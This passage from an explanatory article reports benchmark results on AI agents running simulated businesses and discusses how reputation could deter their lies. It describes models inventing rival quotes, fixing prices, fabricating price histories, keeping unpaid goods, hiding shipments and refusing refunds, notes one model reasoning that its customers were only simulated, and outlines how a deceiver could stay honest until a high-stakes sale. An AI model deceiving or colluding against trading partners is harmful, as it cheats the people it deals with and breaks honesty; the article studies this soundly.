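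Management never intervened and answered every message with the same automated reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon". Rivals could retaliate by cutting prices, as Opus 5 did, but no authority punished a broken agreement or a false quote. A real supplier might stop dealing with a customer who invents rival offers, and a real company could face legal action for fixing prices.

Even so, the least scrupulous agent didn't always win. GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over six Arena runs and still finished first, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. By refusing refunds, Opus 5 saved about $108 per run compared with Sol, which is little next to the final balances TechFeed reports, roughly $7,400 for Sol and $7,000 for Opus 5. Opus 5 could also have lost sales or cooperation because of its conduct, but these totals can't show whether it did.

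By September, the pattern had changed again. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion by the three newer models, but all three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games.

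Each comparison had only four to six runs, so a few unusual ones can change the ranking. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when running a machine alone, with a margin of $2,094 either way. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that its customers were only part of a simulation, so its conduct may not predict how it would treat real customers. The results are best read as examples of what these models can do when told to make money, and they suggest that a newer model isn't necessarily more honest than its predecessor.

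### Who pays for an AI agent's bad reputation

In all of these experiments, the agents dealt with other software, so none of the experiments had people discover an AI's lie and then bargain with it again. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, told people after every round whether the sender of a message had lied, but all the machines in their experiment told the truth.

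It's hard to predict how people would react to a dishonest AI agent. They feel less guilt towards machines and make AI players worse offers, so they might punish the agent more readily than they would a dishonest person. Or they might treat the lie as a software fault, and either forgive the seller who used the agent or blame her for choosing it. An experiment could test this by showing buyers the same lie from a person, an AI agent and an AI agent acting for a named person, then letting them accept or refuse a second offer.

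Many sellers may use the same AI model, so a seller's incentive to lie depends on whether buyers blame her or the model. Suppose a lie earns one seller $10 but has a 30% chance of being exposed, which would cost $100 in lost business. If buyers blame only her, her expected loss is $30, more than the lie earns. If they blame the model, and the 100 sellers who use it share the loss equally, her expected loss is 30 cents. The lie is then profitable for her, while the other 99 sellers lose a total of $29.70 on average. The model's developer would have more reason than any single seller to prevent such lies, because it could lose customers everywhere if buyers distrust the model.

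Buyers can blame a model only if they know which one they are dealing with. In the July Arena runs, the agents used human names, and each knew that its rivals were AI models but not which ones.

The penalty is even weaker when sellers can easily change identities. If the exposed seller can open a new account for $5, she will do that instead of losing $100 in business, and the expected cost of her lie falls to $1.50. Buyers might respond by distrusting every new account, which would hurt honest newcomers. Agents may also become less cooperative when their partners change. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues in which models that had developed cooperation through repeated play cooperated less when their partners varied.

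Software could also make reputations stronger. A buyer's agent could check a seller's entire record before replying, and could report a lie to thousands of other agents at once. The records would have to be tied to the seller herself, so that she couldn't escape them by changing accounts or models.

Even a complete record wouldn't stop a liar who waits for the right moment. Ettinger and Jehiel's game had 20 rounds, one of which counted more than the others. Dishonest human senders often told the truth until that round and then lied. An agent could do the same by being honest in many small sales and lying in a large one.
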